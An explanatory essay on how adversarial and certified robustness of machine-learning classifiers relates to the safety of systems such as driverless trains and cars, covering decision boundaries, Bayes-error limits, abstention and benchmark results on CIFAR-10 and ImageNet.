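# Does making a model more robust make the system around it safer, and by how much?

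## What model robustness and system safety each measure

A machine-learning model is robust when small changes to its input don't change its answer. A system is safe when the harm it does stays below a level that people will tolerate. Robustness is therefore a property of the model alone, while safety also depends on the other software, the machinery, the people and the surroundings in which they work. Developers often offer evidence of robustness as a reason to trust a car, a medical scanner or a chat service that contains a model. This seems reasonable because a model that withstands small disturbances should make fewer mistakes, and fewer mistakes should mean fewer accidents, but the evidence covers only one part of the system. The two ideas also developed separately. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that machine-learning researchers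 and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and very little contact.

### A classifier and its boundary

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier in a car might sort the road signs in a camera's pictures into stop signs and other signs. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the classifier's rule by adjusting its numerical parameters, often millions of them, until its labels mostly agree with the labels that people have attached to example pictures.

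A colour picture 64 pixels on a side is a list of 12,288 numbers, so each such picture is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into a region it labels "stop sign" and a region it labels "other sign". The surface between them is the decision boundary. A clear photograph of a stop sign lies inside the stop region, and its distance from the boundary is its margin. Tilting the sign, dimming the light or putting stickers on it moves the point. If the point crosses the boundary, the label changes, even though any driver would still stop. The textbook chapter *Safety*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a real attack in which a few small stickers led a model to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

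An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. Such examples are easy to make for images because an image has very many pixels and, as the National Academies explain, a tiny change to each adds up to a large change overall. In their illustration, AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, labels a school bus correctly but labels a picture that looks identical to the human eye as an ostrich.

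Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with provable robustness, give the standard definition. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, for a chosen distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the chosen measure of distance. In the picture, the condition holds whenever the margin of x is larger than ε. The condition applies to one input at a time, and no useful classifier can satisfy it everywhere, because any classifier with more than one answer has a boundary and inputs close to it. Whether the condition holds also depends heavily on the measure of distance. A sign tilted by a few degrees looks the same to a driver, but the tilt changes many pixels, so the sign may be far from the upright one by the usual pixel-based measures. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of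 robustness guarantees, note that such measures are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts at all.

To grade a whole model, researchers run it over a test set, a collection of inputs whose right labels they know. Robust accuracy is the share of those inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within ε, an attack being a program that searches the neighbourhood for a change that flips the answer. A search can miss, so this figure may flatter the model. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which there is a proof that no change within ε makes the answer wrong. A proof can fall short of the real margin, so this figure may be too harsh. On a given test set, then,

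certified accuracy ≤ true share of correct and robust answers ≤ robust accuracy.

With ε set to zero all of this collapses into ordinary accuracy.

One way to get such a proof, the subject of the tutorial by Brau and colleagues, is to limit how much a classifier's scores can change when its input changes. A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Suppose the scores, taken together, can never change by more than L times the change in the input, where L is the Lipschitz constant and both changes are measured as straight-line distances. Then the label cannot change if the input moves by less than the gap between the top two scores divided by L√2. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.7, the guarantee covers input changes of up to about 0.5.

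The proof establishes only that the model's answer is stable. If the model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every input the same label, which earns a certificate everywhere but has low accuracy. They also point out that an input an attacker has already altered can carry a certificate for the wrong label. Certified accuracy avoids this problem only because people have already labelled the test set, whereas a car on the road has no such labels to check its model's answers against.

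A further limitation, more important for safety, is that both accuracies count test inputs and give every error the same weight. Misreading a stop sign at a blind crossroads lowers the score by as much as misreading a parking sign in an empty street. The usual training procedures also ignore the severity of errors, because they minimise the average error over the training data. But as the National Academies observe, some scenarios lead to more severe harm than others and so call for much lower error rates.

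### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers define their terms by what can go wrong in the world, not by results on a test set. Harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a pedestrian it has not registered. A hazard does not always end in harm, since the pedestrian may step back or the driver may brake. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Under definitions that the National Academies adapt from international standards, a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use, so the same aircraft has one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in a military role.

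The operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs when the system is in use, comes closest to linking model robustness with system safety. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its importance with conventional software: in some older programs, about a third of the bugs would have taken 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear. Fixing such a bug removes a real defect but barely helps the user. A model may likewise have very many adversarial examples that would rarely occur in use. A companion paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), divides the input space into small cells, estimates the model's robustness in each, and weights the cells by the operational profile. This gives a probability of misclassification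 per input in actual use, which differs from robust accuracy but still gives harmless and fatal errors the same weight.

A guard is a separate component that checks the model's output or the system's action and can override it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) prefer to trust simpler components that monitor the model, because classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how each critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for learned models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A robustness result might be part of that evidence, but engineers disagree about how much it should count.

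### Why a reliable part does not make a safe system

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Robustness contributes to reliability because it affects how often the model errs. Safety depends on what happens when the model errs, and also on what happens when no part of the system errs.

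A driverless train can be safe even if the learned model it uses to spot obstacles sometimes misses one. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* lists other safeguards against accidents. Fences keep most obstacles off the track, platform doors open only when a train is in the station, and pressure sensors in the train's doors prevent them from trapping a passenger even if a vision model fails. Halving the model's error rate might make passengers only slightly safer, since these safeguards already make most of the accidents its errors could cause unlikely.

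The Mars Polar Lander is the opposite case. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals. The onboard software treated these as a sign of touchdown, which is what its engineers had been told such signals would mean, and shut the engines down too early, causing the craft to crash. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have prevented the crash because, as Dulac and colleagues stress, both performed correctly and the fault lay in an interaction the designers had not considered.

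Strengthening one part of a system can make the whole system less safe, because risk depends on both the frequency and the severity of failures. The chapter *Safety* borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion more violent. A thinner tank with a relief valve may be safer. Robust models might similarly increase risk if people relied on them and relaxed other precautions. Cullen and colleagues worry that a deployer who takes a robustness certificate at face value may see no need for any other security measure. This is a conjecture about how deployers behave, but it shows that robustness need not improve safety.

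The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate, which is excellent on the image benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that standards expect of critical subsystems. They conclude that statistical learning alone can hardly bridge the gap. That seems right, but the comparison can easily mislead because the rates are in different units. The 5 percent is the share of pictures labeled wrongly, and a wrong label does not always make a subsystem fail. The actual gap depends on how often it does.

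### From a changed input to harm

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) addresses the link between a model's performance and the safety of the system that uses it. It cites an earlier template for safety cases that included a sample claim that a vehicle would have at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another that an object detector identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images containing them. The template gave no argument for how the detector's performance affected the vehicle's crash rate.

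Their main example is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Suppose glare alters the camera image and the detector fails to mark an approaching car, which is a wrong output. If this happens over several frames, the driving system's internal record of the road shows a clear lane, which is a wrong belief. Based on that record, the system begins the turn, which is a wrong action. If the approaching car cannot stop in time, the cars collide.

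The sequence can break off at any point. A miss in a single frame may do nothing, because the next frame corrects it, and for this reason Salay and colleagues define dangerous errors as patterns over time. One of their sample patterns is a drive in which the detector misses a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30 percent of frames. A miss at long range may be harmless where the same miss close by is not. A guard may refuse the turn, or the other driver may brake. Written as a product, the rate of harm that arrives by this route is

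rate of harm = r × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄,

where r is the rate at which changed inputs occur, p₁ the chance that a changed input produces a wrong output, p₂ the chance that the wrong output becomes a wrong belief, p₃ the chance that the belief leads to a wrong action, and p₄ the chance that the action ends in harm. Robust training aims at p₁, and within p₁ only at the kinds and sizes of change that the training covered. The worth of robustness to safety therefore turns on how much passes along each of the remaining links. Nor are the later factors constants of nature. They are averages over whichever errors the model still makes, so a method that removed mostly harmless errors would lower p₁ and raise the others.

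A chat service has a similar chain. A user rewords a request, the model gives an answer it should have withheld, the service passes the answer on, and somebody acts on it. However, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) note in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that some hazards come from a language model's capabilities and involve no model failure, as when it competently helps a person with bad intentions.

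### Accidents and attackers

The rate r depends on where the changes come from. Accidental changes have ordinary causes, such as fog, low contrast, rain on the lens, a tilted sign or an ageing sensor, and the operational profile determines how often they occur. Engineers can estimate that frequency, at least roughly, and can test the model under these conditions, as researchers have done with photographs of stop signs in harsh environments.

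The profile is a poor guide to attacks because the attacker chooses the change. An input that ordinary driving would not produce in 5,000 years is as good a target as any other, provided the attacker can find it and put it in front of the system. This is how a model with 99.99 percent accuracy in testing can produce mostly wrong predictions under attack, as *Planning for Mistakes* warns. The attacker can also wait for a moment when a wrong prediction would lead to harm. Zhao and colleagues leave malicious changes out of their reliability work because an attacker's behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution. Even so, a successful attack on the model need not make the system less safe. For example, a sticker on a platform that an obstacle detector mistakes for an obstruction will only delay the train.

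Most robustness research has studied the worst change to an input within a small distance, which is the change an attacker would choose. Brau and colleagues describe such changes as easy to compute but unlikely to occur by chance unless they are large. Making a model withstand larger changes of this kind is therefore directly useful where there are attackers. On a road without attackers, its value depends on whether the same training also helps with fog and glare, which can't be determined from the definition of local robustness.

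It is easy to confuse whether robustness contributes to safety at all with how much it contributes. To show that it contributes, it is enough to find one route along which every link holds, so that a wider margin would have prevented some harm without causing as much elsewhere. The chapter *Safety* calls robustness a building block: a system can check whether slightly altered copies of an image receive the same label and, if they do not, hand over to a backup or a person. Estimating how much robustness contributes takes more than one such route. It requires the rate at each link, the severity of the harm at the end, and some idea of what the same effort would have achieved if engineers had spent it on a guard or a lower speed limit.

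## Why a decision boundary leaves some errors unavoidable

Robust training is meant to lower the chance that a changed input produces a wrong output, but it can't lower that chance to zero. Writers on robustness often express this by calling adversarial examples inevitable, which combines three different claims: every useful classifier has some inputs whose label flips under a tiny change; on some tasks, every classifier must make errors; and when each input consists of thousands of numbers, nearly all inputs lie close to an error. The claims have separate proofs and conditions, and their implications for safety are very different.

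### Every classifier has inputs on its boundary

Take a photograph of a stop sign and fade it gradually into a photograph of a speed limit sign. A classifier that labels both photographs correctly must change its answer somewhere along the fade. More exactly, let a and b be two inputs with different labels, and let

x(t) = a + t(b − a), with t running from 0 to 1,

be the blends between them. Let t* be the furthest point such that every blend before it has the label of a. If x(t*) also has the label of a, then some blends with another label lie as close beyond it as one likes. If x(t*) has another label, then the blends just before it have the label of a. Either way, an arbitrarily small change flips the label at x(t*), and the classifier is not locally robust there for any ε above zero.

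Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove this for every classifier that takes real numbers as input and gives at least two answers. The argument only works if the blends are possible inputs, which isn't quite true of digital pictures because their pixel values change in whole steps. The result still holds if ε is at least one step, because a fade that changed one pixel value by one step at a time would contain two neighbouring pictures with different labels.

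The paper's example is a classifier whose input is a single number. In the training data, 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, while 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. A standard software package fitted a rule that outputs 1 whenever 0.932x − 0.647 is at least zero, which puts the boundary at about 0.6946. The rule classifies all five training numbers correctly, but 0.7 has a margin of only 0.0054, and an input of 0.6946 has none. A better procedure might have put the boundary at 0.55, halfway between the classes, and given the nearest training numbers a margin of 0.15, about 28 times as much. Robust training makes useful improvements of this kind, but it only moves the boundary, so the fragile input would then be 0.55.

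A proof that the answer at 0.7 holds for changes of up to 0.005 is still correct if the classifier has fragile inputs elsewhere. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore go too far when they conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile and that no classifier reported as locally robust actually is. Their argument does refute the broader claim, which they quote from earlier work, that a classifier can have a guarantee around every input. It also exposes a weakness in how researchers check robustness. VNN-COMP, a competition for tools that verify neural networks, picks its test inputs at random from existing datasets, and a random pick will usually miss the boundary.

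How much fragile inputs matter for safety depends on how often they occur in the operational profile. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, argue that we should not expect even a perfect classifier to have the same margin for every input. The pictures that gave their trained network the most trouble were also hard for people. A test set full of easy pictures will therefore make a model look more robust than a test set full of hard ones.

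A flip is not always a mistake. Suppose a car's software must label the vehicle ahead as nearer or farther than 50 metres. A correct classifier has to change its label at 50 metres, and one that kept the same label from 49 to 51 metres would be wrong for part of that range. The flip does no harm if the rest of the system treats a vehicle at 49.9 metres much like one at 50.1. So the fact that a classifier can't be robust everywhere doesn't imply a minimum number of errors, let alone accidents.

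### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Errors become unavoidable when the same input can come from more than one class. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a photograph of an animal that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. If some photographs exactly like this one show cats and others show dogs, a classifier must give them all the same label and get some of them wrong. The best it can do is choose the likelier class each time. The error rate of that strategy is the Bayes error,

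Bayes error = average over inputs x of (1 − probability of the likeliest class at x),

and no classifier can go below it, whatever its training.

Suppose a sensor on a driverless train gives a single reading. The readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their mean is 1 when there is an obstacle on the track and −1 when the track is clear. If the two cases are equally likely, the best boundary is at 0, because a reading above 0 more probably comes from an obstacle and a reading below 0 from a clear track. The boundary is two standard deviations from each mean, so 2.3 percent of obstacle readings fall below it and 2.3 percent of clear-track readings fall above it. Even the best boundary therefore misclassifies 2.3 percent of readings, which is the Bayes error.

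If an attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.25 in the worse direction, the error rate rises from 2.3 to 6.7 percent. About 6.1 percent of readings lie within 0.25 of the boundary. The classifier already gets some of these wrong (1.7 percent of all readings), and the shift can turn the rest (4.4 percent of all readings) from right to wrong. If each reading instead moved by 0.25 up or down at random, the error rate would rise only to 3.7 percent, because many shifts would do no harm and some would correct an error.

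| Set-up | Errors with no shift | Errors under the worst shift of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Boundary moved to −0.25 | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Better sensor, standard deviation 0.4 | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Average of two independent readings, standard deviation 0.35 | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Moving the boundary away from 0 raises both the ordinary error rate and the error rate under attack. The worst shift under attack has the same effect as moving the two means to 0.75 and −0.75, so the best boundary is still 0. Training can only choose where the boundary goes, so any further gains have to come from better readings. A modest improvement in the sensor removes nearly three quarters of the ordinary errors and more than half of those under attack. Adding a second reading removes even more, provided the two readings err independently. They would not do so in fog, which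 affects both at once.

Moving the boundary might nevertheless make the train safer. With the boundary at −0.25, missed obstacles fall from 2.3 percent to 0.6 percent, while false alarms rise from 2.3 percent to 6.7 percent. There are more errors in total, but a missed obstacle can kill someone, while a false alarm delays the train by a few minutes.

A classifier can achieve the Bayes error, the lowest error rate possible, and still be dangerous when obstacles are rare. If only one reading in a thousand came from an obstacle, the boundary with the fewest errors would be at about 0.86. The Bayes error would then be 0.05 percent, but the classifier that achieved it would miss 39 percent of obstacles.

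### How far robustness raises the floor

Requiring robustness can raise the lowest possible error rate but cannot lower it. If a classifier is wrong about an input, it is also wrong about that input under attack, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. Every classifier's error rate under attack is therefore at least its ordinary error rate, so it cannot be lower than the Bayes error.

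Zhang and Sun try to calculate the size of the increase. They reason that robust training blurs the classes together by spreading each example's label over its neighbourhood, and they prove that this blurring never lowers the Bayes error. On two synthetic tasks whose inputs are pairs of numbers, it raised the Bayes error from 8.5 to 9.2 percent and from 5.4 to 9.7 percent. For the train sensor, it would raise the Bayes error from 2.3 to only 2.7 percent. That is well short of 6.7 percent because blurring averages over all shifts, while a robust classifier must withstand the worst one. Zhang and Sun therefore add an allowance for inputs close to the boundary between the blurred classes.

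They then apply the method to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. If each pixel value may change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, they calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49 percent certified accuracy. The best certified results they cite for this size of change rose from 53.89 percent in 2017 to 62.84 percent in 2023. This suggests that the field was approaching a limit set by the data.

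The figure of 67.49 percent is less certain than the theorem that the floor exists. Calculating it requires knowing how likely every possible picture is in each class, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun estimate this by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each known picture and adds the bumps together. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and in a space of that size the known pictures are very sparse. The estimated overlap between two classes therefore depends heavily on the width of the bumps. The best results fell below the ceiling, but this is weak support for it, since they would also fall below any higher ceiling.

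The ceiling of 67.49 percent also applies to only one size of change and one measure of distance, since it assumes that every pixel value may change by up to 2/255 of its range. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 41.78 percent when every pixel value may change by up to 8/255, and 69.05 percent for changes of up to 36/255 in straight-line distance. The higher figure does not break the ceiling, because changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 amounts to a straight-line distance of about 111/255, roughly three times what that certificate covers.

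Zhang and Sun also tried a stricter definition, under which a classifier must give every neighbour of an input that neighbour's own true label. On one of the synthetic tasks, certified accuracy fell from 84.24 percent to practically zero. The train sensor would also fail this definition. A bell curve never quite reaches zero, so any reading could come from either case, and no reading could count as robust. Zhang and Sun suggest that the requirement may need rethinking. That seems right, because a standard that every classifier fails can't help anyone choose a safer one.

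### Classes that keep their distance

If the classes do not overlap, the Bayes error is zero and the argument for unavoidable errors no longer applies. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in practice by finding the closest pair of training pictures with different labels in each of four image collections. They measured distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10 is 0.212 apart, while attacks in robustness experiments typically change each pixel value by up to 0.031. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the distance is 0.737 and the usual attack size is 0.1. The distance was smallest for SVHN, another set of pictures of digits, at 0.094 against an attack size of 0.031, and it was that large only after the removal of three duplicate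 or very noisy pictures out of 73,257.

If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. When an input from class A moves by less than r, it is still less than r from class A and more than r from every other class, so its label stays correct. The classifier must still have a boundary, but the boundary runs through a gap that contains no data.

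Zhang and Sun calculate that about a third of CIFAR-10 inputs must fail at a change of 2/255, while the measurement by Yang and colleagues implies that some classifier is right on every training picture for changes up to 27/255. Both can hold because the first result concerns the whole distribution of pictures and the second concerns a finite sample from it. A sample can have clear gaps between its classes even if the distribution does not. Yang and colleagues say their result does not establish perfect accuracy over the whole distribution, only that close pairs from different classes are too rare to appear in the data. The classifier in their proof also has to know in advance where every class lies. Networks trained by existing methods do much worse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the methods.

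Zhang and Sun answer that photography and compression lose information, and that human annotators disagreed on the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 pictures. Such disagreement is good evidence that the minimum error is above zero, but it doesn't show how far above. Overlap between classes is easy to find outside curated pictures. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) checked 13 datasets for a gap between classes of just 0.00001 or more. Eight had one. In the other five, between 3 and 32 percent of the examples had to be removed before a gap appeared, because some examples had very similar features but different labels.

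A deployed system's unavoidable errors therefore depend on what its sensors record. Two road signs may look clearly different in a sharp photograph taken at noon but indistinguishable in one taken at dusk through a dirty lens. Yang and colleagues warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security, and that driving involves a much broader kind of robustness than researchers have studied.

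### Why most inputs can lie close to an error

So far, only the minority of inputs near the boundary or in the overlap have been at risk of misclassification. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove that under certain conditions almost every input is at risk. Their simplest case concerns inputs spread over the surface of a sphere of radius 1.

On an ordinary globe, the southern hemisphere plus a strip north of the equator a tenth of a radius wide (about 640 kilometres on the Earth) covers 55 percent of the surface. On a sphere in 1,001 dimensions, a hemisphere plus the same strip covers more than 99.5 percent, because in high dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. By a classical theorem, the isoperimetric inequality, any other region that covers half of the sphere grows at least as much as a hemisphere does when one adds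 every point within a given distance.

The consequence for classifiers takes three steps. Choose a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. The rest of the sphere, where the classifier gives other labels, then covers at least half, so by the isoperimetric inequality the points within ε of it cover nearly everything. An input from the chosen class is safe only if it lies outside this enlarged region. In n dimensions, the chance that a random input from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is therefore at least

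1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. The bound holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary.

For a given n and ε, the bound depends on V. With n = 1,001 and ε = 0.1, an evenly spread class has V = 1, and the bound is 99.6 percent. If the density of the class anywhere exceeds about 240 times the even level, the bound falls to zero and guarantees nothing. Real pictures are very far from evenly spread, since neighbouring pixels mostly have similar values. Shafahi and colleagues' version for pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1 depends on concentration in the same way. It is also weak for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, which robustness experiments commonly use.

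"Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?" rejects the popular explanation that a large number of dimensions itself makes classifiers easy to fool. Replacing each pixel of a digit picture with a block of four identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions. It also doubles both the straight-line distance between any two pictures and the change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the problem is as hard as before. The paper then compares enlarged digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training (training on attacked inputs). The paper attributes the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures. It concludes that the question in its title is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

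Some later proofs place a condition on the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, have adversarial examples when their parameters are random. Training is meant to move the parameters away from random values, so we can infer little from the proof about how vulnerable a trained model must be.

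### Why random noise seldom finds the error

A nearby error is dangerous only if something moves the input towards it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger a random change must be than the smallest change that causes an error. Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies at distance r. An attacker who moves the input straight towards the boundary needs a change of size r. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random change's length goes towards the boundary, so the change must be about r√d long. For the ImageNet pictures in their experiments, √d is about 400.

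The calculation assumes that the boundary doesn't bend much. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure this directly in so many dimensions, so they tested the calculation's predictions. If an attacker can use only m randomly selected directions out of d, the smallest change that causes an error should be √(d/m) times as large as it would be with all d. In four networks, the measured factor was on average within 10 percent of the prediction, even when m was a hundredth of d. The factor is then only 10, so an attacker limited to a small share of the directions is nearly as dangerous as one who can use them all. In one example, a change made only of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" caused a network to label a picture a pineapple.

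In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared attacks and random noise on the same pictures. They trained networks to tell two classes apart, found the smallest successful attack on each picture where one existed, and then tried 2,000 random changes on that picture. For German traffic signs, attacks succeeded on 77 percent of test pictures in the median pair of classes. With random changes up to twice as large as the attack, at least one of the 2,000 fooled the network on only 0.36 percent of those vulnerable pictures. The share was 5.1 percent at up to five times the size and 36 percent at up to ten times. For two networks trained on ImageNet, random changes up to ten times as large as the attack succeeded on 2.5 and 1.4 percent of vulnerable pictures.

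A manufacturer could therefore test a sign classifier with heavy random noise, find almost no errors, and still sell a model that an attacker can fool on most signs. Adding noise during training doesn't solve the problem either. In experiments on CIFAR-10 by Sutton and colleagues, it lowered accuracy considerably and barely reduced the success of attacks. But where there is no attacker and the disturbances are random, most of these weaknesses will never cause a wrong output, so removing them will prevent few accidents.

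The distance to the nearest error is nevertheless linked to the rate of accidental errors. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) derives the link from another isoperimetric inequality, for normally distributed noise. Suppose noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value of a picture, and the classifier gets 1 percent of the noisy copies wrong. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.3σ of an error. In a colour picture 64 pixels on a side, the noise moves the picture by about 111σ, so the original picture is about 48 times as far from such a copy as the error is. For the nearest error to be twice as far from the typical noisy copy, the classifier's error rate in noise would have to fall below two in a million. A large enough increase in the distance from noisy pictures to the nearest error must therefore greatly reduce accidental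 errors from this kind of noise.

Most disturbances on the road fall between random noise and a deliberate attack. Rain, glare and dirt change many pixels together in patterns that no attacker chose. None of these theorems gives the factor that applies to such disturbances, so it can only be found by testing under those conditions.

### Refusing to answer near the boundary

All of these limits assume that the classifier must label every input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds a "no answer" output. It calls a classifier globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label or at least one gets "no answer". Without that output, regions with different labels touch, so some inputs within ε of each other get different labels. A classifier can meet the definition by refusing to answer throughout a strip of width ε between those regions.

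Leino and colleagues' network uses the Lipschitz test described earlier, answering only if its top score leads every other score by more than a change of size ε could overturn. Any answer it gives is then locally robust. A network could meet the definition by always refusing, so they train theirs on examples for which refusal is never the right answer. Special training is not strictly necessary, since, as *Beyond Robustness* (2021) observes, any classifier becomes globally robust if it refuses wherever its answer can't be shown to be stable.

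If the train sensor refuses to answer whenever the reading is within 0.25 of the boundary, wrong answers fall from 2.3 to 0.6 percent without an attacker, and the sensor refuses 6.1 percent of the time. Against an attacker who can shift each reading by 0.25, wrong answers fall from 6.7 to 2.3 percent, but the attacker can force a refusal on a further 13.6 percent of readings. Shafahi and colleagues anticipated that an attacker who can no longer cause a wrong label may still push inputs into the "don't know" class. Refusal also does not prevent stable errors, such as the wrong label for an obstacle that gives a reading of −0.5.

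Whether the exchange improves safety depends on what the train does when it gets no answer. At ten readings a second, the sensor would refuse about once every 1.6 seconds on a clear track. The train would hardly move if it braked at every refusal, but if it ignored them it would hit some obstacles, because the sensor also refuses at times when an obstacle is present. It could wait for the next reading, which helps if the noise changes from one reading to the next and the train is still far enough away to stop. A car halfway through a left turn has less time to wait, and stopping there may be dangerous. The designers of the surrounding system, including any guard that takes over after a refusal, have to decide what to do in each case.

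## What robust training achieves on benchmarks

Ordinary training tends to shrink margins, the distances between inputs and the decision boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) measured this on three collections of small pictures, using an attack to estimate the margins after each pass through the training data. The average margin jumped after the first pass and then drifted down, even while test error was still falling. When the same networks were trained adversarially, the average margin stayed fairly high. The networks were therefore capable of wider margins, but ordinary training did not reward them.

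### How adversarial and certified training work

Adversarial training repeatedly replaces the training pictures with the worst versions that a search can find, meaning those with the highest loss. The loss measures how far the network's scores are from the right answer.

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. For each picture, search within distance ε for the change that raises the loss most. The search usually takes small steps that increase the loss and pulls the picture back whenever it strays beyond ε.
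3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.
4. Go on to the next batch and search afresh, because the boundary has moved.

In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over examples (x, y) of the maximum of loss(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The search only approximates the maximum loss. As Brau and colleagues point out, training therefore lowers an estimate at or below the true worst-case loss, and it guarantees nothing about errors the search missed.

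Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, treats each pixel value as a range, say 98 to 102, and calculates the range that every later quantity in the network could take. If the right label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest, no change within ε can alter the answer. Training lowers the loss calculated from these pessimistic scores. The ranges are often much too wide. For example, if a network subtracts a pixel value from itself, the result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −4 to 4 because it treats the two copies as independent. A network trained this way has to be simple enough for the bounds to work, which reduces its accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes newer methods that train on a blend of the attacked scores and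 the pessimistic ones. De Palma improved the results further by also training the certified network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. Lipschitz networks, which limit how fast the scores can change, can also provide certificates.

### The scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the most widely used leaderboard for robust accuracy. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack programs, and also accepts results from stronger attacks tailored to a particular model. A copy of the leaderboard from late 2020, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, includes the 2018 model that made adversarial training the standard method. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best certified accuracy so far from Lipschitz networks. The table combines results from these three sources. "Per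 pixel" means that every pixel value may change by up to the stated amount, and "in total" means that the amount limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

| Test and size of change | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% robust |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% robust |
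| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | Best on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% robust |
| CIFAR-10, 128/255 in total | Best on RobustBench | 95.54% | 84.97% robust |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 in total | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% certified |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 in total | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% certified |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% robust |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | Adversarial training, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% robust |
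| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | Best on RobustBench | 78.62% | 59.68% robust |
| ImageNet, 36/255 in total | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% certified |
| ImageNet, 255/255 in total | LipNeXt, trained for larger changes | 41.0% | 22.4% certified |

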